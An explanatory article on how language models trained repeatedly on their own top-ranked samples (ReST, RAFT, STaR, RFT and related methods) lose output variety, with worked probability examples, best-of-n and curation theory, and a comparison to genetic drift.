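# Mode collapse when a language model is trained on its own top-ranked samples

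## How language models are trained on their own best samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model with its own outputs. A developer samples several outputs for each prompt, scores them, keeps the best and trains the model further on those. This cycle is called a round, and the improved model can then go through another. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that people find it much easier to pick the best answer from a group than to write a good one, and for mathematics or code a program can do the picking. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a common way to fine-tune models for mathematical reasoning.

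Repeated rounds of this training can concentrate probability on a few outputs, which the model then produces again and again even though others would be just as good. Researchers call this mode collapse. Following one prompt through one round shows how it could arise.

### One prompt, four samples, one winner

Take the prompt "Suggest a name for a bakery". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is therefore a product:

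π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The temperature setting controls how random the samples are. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same output every time.

Suppose the policy can give only four names: The Corner Loaf, The Golden Crust, Flour and Salt, and Early Rise. Each has a probability of 25%, and a batch of samples happens to contain all four. Each name gets a reward, which is a score from a reward model (a second network trained on human judgements), an automatic checker or a person. Say the rewards are 0.83, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n samples, so only The Corner Loaf goes into the training set.

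Fine-tuning then works exactly as pre-training does, Patel explains, only on a smaller and better dataset. The training program feeds in the text and adjusts the model's parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The quantity it minimises is the negative log-likelihood:

Loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Two of the four names begin with "The", so the policy gives "The" a probability of 0.5, then "Corner" 0.5, then "Loaf" 1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.69 + 0 = 1.39 in natural logarithms. Suppose training lowers it to 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 40% for the whole name. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the other three names now share 60%, say 20% each, even though no training example marked them as bad and their rewards were almost as high.

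Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p over all outputs, and it is zero when one output is certain. Four equally likely names have an entropy of 2 bits. The round above lowers it only slightly, to 1.92 bits. If later rounds brought the shares to 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, it would fall to 0.85 bits.

### The ReST algorithm

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an algorithm with two nested loops and tested it on machine translation. The algorithm starts from a model already trained on human examples, in this case source sentences paired with human translations.

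In the Grow step, the current policy generates translations of each source sentence at a temperature of 0.8. It produces 100 per sentence for a German–English dataset, 25 for a Chinese–English dataset about a hundred times larger, and 1,000 for an in-house English–Chinese dataset. The human translations go into the same pool, and a reward model scores everything in it from 0 to 1 for training.

In the Improve step, the policy trains only on items whose reward exceeds a threshold τ. To filter out the rest, the formula multiplies each item's loss by a factor F, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If τ is 0.8, translations that score 0.81 and 0.99 count equally, and one that scores 0.79 is ignored. This method, called threshold selection, can keep many outputs for one prompt, unlike best-of-n selection.

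The Improve step then repeats on the same pool with a higher threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues took their thresholds from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0.0 keeps the whole pool, and skipped the lower values when they ran fewer steps. The first threshold that filters the pool must be above the pool's average reward. Each increase leaves a smaller, higher-reward training set. Because language models overfit small datasets quickly, each Improve step trains the previous policy further at a lower learning rate. After the last threshold, the Grow step samples a new pool from the latest policy.

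Sampling takes the most compute, so several Improve steps share one Grow step. The experiments used up to five Improve steps per pool but no more than two Grow steps, and reward-model scores rose as training proceeded. The two loops affect mode collapse differently because successive Improve steps raise the threshold and keep fewer samples from a fixed pool, whereas a second Grow step draws a new pool from a policy already trained on selected samples.

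The human translations stay in the mixture to keep the policy from drifting too far from the original data. But they have to pass the same filter, and with 100 samples and one human translation per sentence, they make up only about 1% of the pool. How well they limit this drift at a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99 therefore depends on how many of them the reward model scores that highly.

Another weakness of a single threshold for all prompts is that hard sentences may contribute no training data, as Gulcehre and colleagues note themselves. They also tried setting a separate threshold for each sentence, for example at a percentile of that sentence's scores. This brings the procedure closer to best-of-n selection.

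### Relatives of ReST

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, appeared a few months before ReST (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). It samples 8, 16 or 32 outputs for each prompt in a batch of 2,048, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the current model on the kept outputs for two passes before moving to the next batch. Each batch has one fine-tuning stage, in place of ReST's series of rising thresholds. Since RAFT ranks outputs and ignores their absolute scores, every prompt contributes exactly one output, even when all its samples are poor. Dong and colleagues note that the procedure approximates a policy that puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. For the bakery prompt, that policy would answer The Corner Loaf every time. The actual runs lasted only 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 samples per prompt, and 15 to 18 with 8, so they may not have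 come close to that limit.

*STaR*, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is an older method for questions with known answers. It has the model write out its reasoning before answering, using greedy decoding, and keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it prompts the model again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, it is added to the training set without the hint. Each round then fine-tunes the original pre-trained model rather than the latest one, to avoid overfitting. This keeps parameter changes from accumulating across rounds, but the feedback loop remains because the latest model still writes the data for the next round.

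Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for problems whose solutions a program can mark right or wrong. With a reward of 0 or 1, every threshold between the two selects the same samples, so ReST's series of Improve steps with rising thresholds reduces to a single step. Their version, ReST-EM, adds no human solutions to the pool and restarts from the base model each round. Restarting gave similar results to continuing from the latest model on the trained task, and much better results on other tasks. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting data (here, by sampling and filtering) and refitting a model to the data.

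The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning", or RFT, also refers to one specific recipe. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics questions and discarded the wrong ones. They kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, added the original human solutions, trained the pre-trained model on the result and stopped after one round. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which 5.25 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model gave more correct solutions (88.7) but fewer distinct ones (2.78), and the recipe did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on the training questions. Sampling at a higher temperature raised the number of distinct solutions to 4.77 but produced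 slightly fewer correct ones.

Most of these methods build on expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced for the board game Hex. A tree search, the "expert", looks ahead and finds better moves than a neural network, the "apprentice", would choose on its own. The network learns to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as a cycle of mutual improvement and classes the game-playing program AlphaZero as the same kind of method. When a language model trains on its own best samples, sampling and selection replace the tree search.

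| Method | Samples per prompt | What it keeps | Model it fine-tunes | Human outputs in the training set | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | 25 to 1,000 | Everything above a rising threshold | Latest policy | Yes, if they pass the filter | One or two |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | The highest-scoring sample | Latest policy | No | About 10 to 18 |
| STaR | One, plus one with a hint after a failure | Reasoning that reaches the right answer | Original model | No | Until accuracy levels off |
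| ReST-EM | Many | Every correct sample | Original model | No | A few |
| RFT | Up to 100 | One correct solution per distinct equation list | Original model | Yes | One |

These labels are used more loosely than the table suggests. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the same method, and its version usually keeps all the correct samples for a prompt when the reward is right-or-wrong. The language-model methods all discard the failures, as *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) observes of STaR, RFT and ReST-EM. This positive-only training raises the probability of good samples and makes no direct use of bad ones, whereas pairwise preference training uses a preferred and a rejected output together.

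### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which a few outputs take most of the probability although other acceptable outputs exist. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it similarly, as a growing preference in aligned models for a narrow set of responses over the wider space of plausible ones. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it more strictly. They say a model has collapsed if its outputs repeat or resemble one another more often than those of the population it should represent. Their definition is easier to test, but it needs a target population, which survey answers have but bakery names lack unless somebody decides how varied the names should be.

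Model collapse, as distinct from mode collapse, is the degradation that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, with no reward or filter to select samples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first. Later the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models degrade when synthetic data replace the real data, but found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data.

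The literature does not reliably distinguish model collapse from mode collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. One of these, in which the model loses or blurs whole clusters of the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse". The practical difference is whether the samples are filtered before training. Without a filter, errors can build up and the text itself can get worse, whereas filtering may improve each output's score while the range of outputs shrinks. The two processes share a mechanism, since an output that is not sampled in one round is missing from the next training set with or without a filter.

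### Measuring variety: collision probability and pass@k

Average reward does not reveal mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that no score given to outputs one at a time can reveal it, because a collapsed policy's outputs are good on the dimension that the score measures. Detecting collapse requires comparing several samples for the same prompt.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt are identical, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities, Σp². For the four bakery names, it is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 when each has a probability of 25%, and 0.73 when the probabilities are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Its inverse is the effective number of choices, which falls here from 4 to about 1.4. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the target population, so a ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse. Three of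 the four models they tested on survey questions started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. Next-token fine-tuning can therefore restore variety when the training data contain it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a different target, because it trains the model on a selection of its own samples.

Exact matches between outputs are informative when the outputs are short. Two long essays almost never match word for word, even if they make the same points in the same order, so for longer texts Skobelev and colleagues use a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead. RFT uses equation lists for much the same purpose, treating two solutions with the same calculations as one.

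Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For example, suppose one policy solves each of 100 problems in 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A second, collapsed policy always gives the same output for a given problem and is right on 30 of the 100, so its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 30%. The collapsed policy is better if users see one answer, but much worse if a checker can choose among five.

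*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that estimating pass@k by putting a measured pass@1 into the formula above gives results that are consistently too low. The remedy is to draw n samples, where n is greater than k, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so a policy that always gives the same memorised correct solution to each problem scores 100% for every k.

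### When concentration is wanted

Low entropy is not harmful in itself. If a question has one right answer and the output consists of that answer alone, the ideal policy has an entropy of zero and a collision probability of 1. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that in mathematics and programming, training on correct outputs raised pass@1 and left pass@20 and pass@50 stable, while the outputs became less varied. The paper describes the loss of variety as a possible form of mode collapse, but not an inherently harmful one where correctness matters more than diversity. The stable pass@50 supports that reading, since the model had not visibly lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before.

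Mode collapse matters more when a prompt has many acceptable answers. Someone who asks for ten bakery names wants ten different names. A simulated survey can't be used to study minority opinions if every respondent holds the majority one. If a brainstorming tool gives every user the same idea, the users as a group get only one idea from it.

Variety also matters during training, even for questions with a single right answer, because each round can only select from what the policy samples. When Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR without the hints, the loop eventually stopped solving new training problems because it received no signal from the ones it failed. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT improved faster at first on mathematics problems than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also uses the failed samples, but RAFT's entropy dropped quickly and GRPO eventually overtook it.

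## How selecting the best sample concentrates probability

RAFT would lose entropy even if its training had no faults, because selection alone concentrates probability. The simplest way to see this is to assume that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that after each round the policy gives every output exactly the probability that the selection step would pick it. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that training on best-of-n winners pulls the policy towards the distribution those winners come from. A model that could represent any distribution would reach it, given unlimited samples.

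### The best-of-n formula

Suppose a prompt has a finite number of possible outputs and no two have the same reward. Let F(y) be the total probability of output y and everything ranked below it, and let F⁻(y) be the same total without y. All n samples rank at or below y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all n rank strictly below it with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The best sample is y itself when the first of these happens and the second does not:

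π_new(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Sessa and colleagues write it as a product, with q standing for F⁻(y) / F(y):

π_new(y) = π(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

The middle factor is a penalty that grows exponentially with n for any output ranked below the top one. The last factor lies between 1 and n, so one round can multiply an output's probability by at most n.

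The result depends on how the rewards rank the samples, not on the size of the gaps between them. In the bakery example, The Corner Loaf beat The Golden Crust by 0.83 to 0.81, and it would have gained as much probability if the scores had been 0.83 and 0.10. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this insensitivity to the size of the gap makes best-of-n harder to exploit through errors in the reward model. It is a drawback for variety, because a negligible difference in quality has the same effect as a large one.

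### Five outputs over three rounds

In this example, a prompt has five possible outputs, A to E, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Ranked by reward from best to worst, they are D, A, B, C, E, so the policy rarely produces the best output. With n = 4, D is selected if it appears at least once among the four samples, which gives it a new probability of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. A is selected if D is absent and at least one sample is A, which has probability 0.9⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.594.

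The last column of the table gives the win rate, the chance that an output of the new policy has a higher reward than an output of the original policy, counting ties as half.

| Rounds | D | A | B | C | E | Entropy (bits) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 2.01 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.594 | 0.061 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 1.24 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.185 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.69 | 90% |
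| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 95% |

A gains probability in the first round because it ranks above everything except D, and it is still the most common output when that round ends. D overtakes it only in the second round. The third round adds five points to the win rate and removes almost all the remaining variety. Such diminishing returns are unavoidable because best-of-n can win at most n/(n+1) of comparisons with the original policy, as Beirami and colleagues prove. That limit is already 80% for n = 4.

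Entropy can rise in one round before falling in later ones. If a policy gives a bad output 90% of the time and a good one 10%, one round of best-of-4 raises the good one's probability to 34% and the entropy from 0.47 to 0.93 bits. Two more rounds reduce the entropy to 0.01 bits. A developer who measured entropy only after the first round would wrongly conclude that the method increases variety.

### Why the rounds compound

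One round of best-of-n changes the probability that a sample ranks at or below y from F(y) to F(y)ⁿ. Each further round raises the result to the nth power again, so after t rounds the probability is F(y) to the power nᵗ, the same as after a single round with nᵗ samples. Similarly, in a knockout tournament, the best of four winners, each the best of four, is the best of 16. Sessa and colleagues use this identity to approach a large best-of-n through a series of rounds that each need only a few samples.

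If the model perfectly learns the distribution of selected samples in each round, three rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-64, and ten rounds equal best-of-1,048,576. A top-ranked output that starts with a probability of one in a million would then reach 65% after ten rounds and 98% after eleven. A real training loop that draws four samples per prompt would be very unlikely to find that output in its first few rounds, and would meanwhile raise the probability of the best outputs it did find.

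*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n converges to a limiting policy whenever n is at least 2 and the original policy gives every output a nonzero probability. In a game where two policies each try to produce the output with the higher reward, no rival can beat the limiting policy more than half the time. In the example above, only a policy that always answers D meets this condition.

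### How far the policy moves

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(π_new(y) / π(y)) over outputs drawn from the new policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Beirami and colleagues showed that best-of-n moves the policy by at most log n − (n−1)/n, which many earlier papers had wrongly given as the exact value. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64 nats, and the policy in the example moves by 0.55. After three rounds, equivalent to n = 64, the bound is 3.17 and the true figure is 2.29.

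The formula overestimates how far the policy moves when the same output appears more than once among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the original policy's collision probability. The formula is therefore almost exact for long essays, but it can be much too high for short outputs. In their simplest case, with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

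Moving all the probability onto an output that started at probability p gives a KL divergence from the original policy of log(1/p) nats, which is 2.30 for D and only 0.69 for an output that started at 0.5. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that the model still produces varied outputs, particularly when the outputs are short.

### Why a fixed threshold stops the process

Now suppose the developer uses threshold selection, and A, B and D pass while C and E fail. The passing outputs have a total probability of 0.80. Dividing each one's probability by 0.80 gives A 0.50, B 0.375 and D 0.125, so D is still only a quarter as likely as A despite its higher reward. This first round lowers entropy from 2.01 bits to 1.41. In later rounds every sample passes, so the distribution doesn't change again.

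*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the distribution of selected samples for mathematics problems as the policy's own distribution over lines of reasoning, conditioned on a correct answer. Selection preserves the relative probabilities of correct outputs only within the same prompt. If every prompt gets the same number of samples, easy prompts produce more correct outputs than hard ones and are overrepresented in the training set.

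Yao and colleagues note that papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n. When the reward is only right or wrong, all the correct samples tie for the highest score, so keeping every top-scoring sample amounts to threshold selection. The important distinction is whether an output has to beat a fixed threshold or the other samples.

Selecting samples by comparing them with each other still concentrates probability when the selection is mild. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) treats best-of-n as one end of a family of rules that keep the top few samples of a batch, with no selection at the other end. In the five-output example, keeping the best two of four brings D's probability to 0.198, 0.382, 0.674 and 0.942 over four ideal rounds. Probability concentrates on D more slowly than with best-of-4,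 but the end result is the same.

A rising threshold eventually has the same effect. If the threshold rises above B's reward, A and D remain, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20. If it then rises above A's reward, only D remains. ReST's rising thresholds also narrow the set of outputs, although several may still pass the last one.

### When the best sample does not always win

People who pick a favourite do not always pick the one a reward model would score highest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a training loop that allows for this. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for a prompt. The user enlarges one, the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset, and someone may train the next model on them.

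In their K-choice model, the policy produces K independent samples and a person picks sample y with probability

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K)))

where r is the reward. The size of a reward difference now matters. In a choice between two bakery names with rewards of 0.83 and 0.81, the better one wins 50.5% of the time, whereas best-of-2 would select it every time.

If the next policy learns the distribution of picked samples perfectly, each output's probability changes by a factor H:

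p_new(y) = p(y) × H(y)

H(y) is K times the chance that y is chosen over K − 1 other random samples. Since that chance cannot exceed 1, H(y) cannot exceed K. With K = 4, for example, an output with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 4% after one round of selection. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a small K therefore slows concentration.

As K grows, the random rivals average out and H(y) approaches exp(r(y)) divided by the policy's average of exp(r). Repeating this for t rounds gives

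p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(t × r(y))

A standard reinforcement learning objective, which maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, has the same solution. Its best policy is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), so the two solutions match when β = 1/t. Running more rounds is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, even though nobody chose to weaken it and the training never used the reward directly.

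Sessa and colleagues found a similar equivalence for best-of-n. The reward is log F(y), apart from a correction for repeated samples, and β is 1/(n−1). Since t rounds of best-of-n equal one round with nᵗ samples, the penalty after t rounds is 1/(nᵗ−1). This shrinks exponentially with t, while the K-choice penalty shrinks as 1/t. If the bakery names start at 25% each, The Corner Loaf reaches 99% after two ideal rounds of best-of-4. Under the K-choice model, with the rewards given earlier, it would need about 235 rounds even with unlimited candidates.

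### Reward rises by using up variety

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in each round. It concerns the average of exp(r) rather than of r itself:

new average of exp(r) ≥ old average of exp(r) + ((K−1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

Here r* is the highest reward the original policy can reach, and the variance is taken over the current policy's outputs. Suppose two outputs are equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0, and K is 2. The average of exp(r) is 1.86 and its variance is 0.74, so the bound guarantees that the average rises by at least 0.14. It actually rises by 0.20, because the better output's probability rises from 50% to 62%.

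The guaranteed gain depends on differences in reward, which selection removes. Since the average of exp(r) cannot exceed exp(r*), the gains must add up to a finite total. The variances must then also have a finite sum, so the variance approaches zero and the average approaches its maximum.

A further theorem shows that, as the loop repeats, the policy converges to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward and rescaled to add up to 1. If only one output has the highest reward, its probability converges to 1. If several share it, they keep their original relative probabilities in this idealised setting, because H depends on an output only through its reward.

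The loop can also get stuck on outputs that don't have the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues show that a policy stops changing exactly when all its outputs have the same reward, whatever that reward is. A policy that produces only E, the worst output in the earlier example, would therefore never change. The convergence theorem rules this out by assuming that the original policy gives the top outputs some probability and that learning is perfect, so their probability never falls to zero.

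The same paper illustrates the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images, and K-choice selection kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the probability the classifier gave to its top class for each image. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions grew more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. These results support the direction of change the theory predicts, but only for images, since the experiments did not test language models.

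### When the judges disagree

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the K-choice model to judges who differ in taste by adding independent random noise to each candidate's reward. The noise represents both differences between people and inconsistency within one person. The policy still converges to the original distribution restricted to a subset of outputs, now those with the highest average of exp(reward + noise). Disagreement of this kind averages out over many choices. For finite K, the proof requires the noise to have the same distribution for every output. The paper also shows that the results apply to each prompt separately, which makes them relevant to language models.

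Zhao and colleagues also found that when other outputs have rewards close to the highest, a small change in the rewards can produce a final policy that shares no outputs with the old one. For example, if D's reward were 0.80 and A's 0.79, lowering D's by 0.02 would change the final policy from always producing D to always producing A. An error in a reward model that is too small to matter in a single comparison can therefore determine what the policy produces after many rounds.

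Disagreement can preserve variety if it has more structure. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, suppose that two groups have different favourites, and that each selection uses the reward of one group, chosen at random. With many candidates, an output's multiplier becomes

q × exp(r₁(y)) / Z₁ + (1−q) × exp(r₂(y)) / Z₂

where q is the share of selections made by the first group, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the policy's current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). As the first group's favourites become common, Z₁ rises and their advantage shrinks, while outputs that please the second group keep theirs. The policy settles on a mixture in which the first group's favourites hold a share close to q.

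How close the share gets to q depends on how much each group likes the other's favourites. If the paper's measure of this overlap is 0.1 for both groups and q is one half, the share ends up between 44% and 56%. The proof assumes that outputs outside both sets of favourites always lose probability, so a compromise that is neither group's favourite disappears. Variety can still shrink within each group's favourites.

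More judges help variety when they take turns choosing, but not when every output has to satisfy all of them. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner filters its outputs and the public then filters what is left. If their favourite outputs overlap, only the shared ones survive. If their favourites are identical, the model converges on them exponentially fast.

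### Where real models depart from the ideal

All these convergence results assume that the new policy reproduces the selected distribution exactly. *The Alignment Game* acknowledges that this leaves out optimisation error, noise and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. A real fine-tuning run takes a limited number of steps and usually moves the model only part of the way to the selected distribution. If the model learned exactly, one round of best-of-4 would raise The Corner Loaf from 25% to 68%, whereas the earlier illustration assumed a rise to 40%. Restarting each round from the original model would also give the same result as continuing from the latest one, but the choice did matter for ReST-EM.

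A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on the top-ranked sample for one prompt changes the probabilities for others, including prompts that were not in the batch. The theory treats each prompt's output distribution separately, so it can't predict whether a pattern learned on one prompt will spread to others.

The assumption of unlimited samples matters just as much. A model that perfectly fitted RAFT's single winner for a prompt would immediately give it a probability of 100%. In the five-output example, A wins the first round 59% of the time, and D's probability would then be zero before the second round. With perfect learning, probability concentrates gradually only when the training set contains the whole selected distribution. Real runs fall between these extremes because they learn imperfectly from few samples.

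The formulas for very large K are also approximations. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* bounds their error on the favoured outputs by a multiple of √(log K / K). This square root is 0.59 at K = 4 and still 0.21 at K = 100, so the match with a penalty of 1/t is loose when a person chooses among four candidates.

Finally, the theorems describe convergence to the outputs that score highest under a fixed reward, whether or not those outputs are good. A reward model can mistakenly give its highest score to a bad text. After enough ideal rounds, the policy would converge on that text even if it almost never produced it at the start.

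## Why one of several equally good outputs takes over

When several outputs pass a fixed threshold, an ideal round leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, as it did for A, B and D in the five-output example. Trained models often behave differently. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) tested three methods of repeated self-improvement, using 50 samples per problem to measure variety, and found that correct answers became less varied from round to round with all three. Correctness can't explain why some of these answers displaced others, since all were correct.

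### Any split among equal outputs earns the same reward

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The policy's average reward is then the total probability of its correct outputs. A policy that produces each of five correct outputs 20% of the time has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that always produces the same one.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the general result that every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs maximises this objective. They call this indifference, and propose a training objective that favours an even split. Without such an addition, the reward neither pushes the policy towards collapse nor helps a collapsed policy recover. How probability ends up divided among the correct outputs depends on the details of training, including chance in sampling.

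### How finite samples remove variety

If five equally good outputs each have a probability of 0.2, the chance H that two independent draws differ is 1 minus the collision probability, or 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.80. Suppose the developer keeps m samples for the prompt and the new policy matches their frequencies exactly, so that an output with three of eight kept samples gets a probability of 3/8.

Now draw two outputs from the new policy. Each is a copy of one of the m kept samples. With probability 1/m, both copy the same sample and are identical. Otherwise they copy two different samples, which were independent draws from the old policy and therefore differ with the old probability H. On average, then,

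H_new = (1 − 1/m) × H

and after t rounds

H_t = (1 − 1/m)ᵗ × H₀

Starting from 0.80, the expected chance that two draws differ falls as follows:

| Kept samples per prompt (m) | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The takeover depends on m, the number of samples kept per prompt, not on the size of the training set. A developer who keeps one sample for each of a million prompts still has m = 1.

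Individual runs vary widely around these averages. With m = 8, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the five outputs is missing from the first round's training set. A missing output's probability drops to zero, and in this model it can never come back. The remaining outputs can gain or lose probability in any round until only one is left.

None of the five outputs has an advantage, so each takes over in a fifth of all runs. The average probability of each output over many runs would still be about 20%, even after every run had collapsed.

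### The parallel with genetic drift

Biologists call the same process genetic drift. In the standard Wright–Fisher model, each generation consists of random copies of the previous generation's genes. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, derive the formula above by the same argument for N individuals with two gene copies each, so 2N replaces m. Variation halves in about 2N × log 2 generations, or about 28 million years for a million people with a generation time of 20 years. A training loop that keeps eight samples per prompt loses half its variety in a little over five rounds.

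*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) suggests that drift can explain the loss of diversity reported in language models trained on their own text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that this explanation is exact for a unigram model, a very simple text model that draws each word independently from a fixed list of frequencies. A word's expected frequency stays the same from round to round, but a word with frequency p has a chance of (1 − p)ᴹ of being absent from a batch of M words. Rare words therefore usually disappear first.

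This loss starts long before the model is down to a single word. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates that total collapse takes around a million rounds with batches of a million words, and bounds how many distinct words survive until then. The proof covers only unigram models, but the bounds also held in runs with models that take preceding words into account. Riis does not claim that transformers, the networks behind current language models, follow these equations literally.

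Drift is slower when fine-tuning moves the policy only part of the way towards the kept samples. Riis analyses a similar case, in which new text replaces only a fraction α of the old, which multiplies the variance of each step by α². A policy that moves halfway therefore drifts as slowly as one that moves all the way with four times as many samples, so m = 8 behaves like m = 32. Moving halfway also leaves an output that is missing from one batch with half its probability, so it can still return in the next.

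In biology, mutation replaces some of the variation that drift removes, and Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues calculate where the two balance. In training, if each kept sample had a 1% chance of being a new, equally good output, H would settle at about 0.14 for m = 8 and 0.67 for m = 100. Human examples could supply such outputs, but a model trained only on its own samples has to produce them itself.

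### One set of parameters for every prompt

The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its output probabilities for different prompts do not drift independently. This can preserve variety. For example, a bakery name that was never sampled may keep some probability because the model has learned similar names from prompts about cafés. Shared parameters can also spread a chance preference from one prompt to others, and then variety falls faster than the formula predicts.

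Liu and Han (2026) found an extreme case of such spreading in *Break Step*. They had a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, continue 4,200 Wikipedia passages, kept 2,100 of the continuations after a quality filter, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. vLLM, the software that ran the model, generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. When the whole batch shares one seed, every prompt gets the same sequence of random draws, which favours the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts.

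Diversity fell quickly only when all prompts shared one random seed and every round reused it. In that case, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds, and one phrase appeared in nearly every sample. When the shared seed changed between rounds, the proportion ended at 0.95. When each prompt had its own seed, the proportion stayed above 0.99, even if the prompt reused that seed every round.

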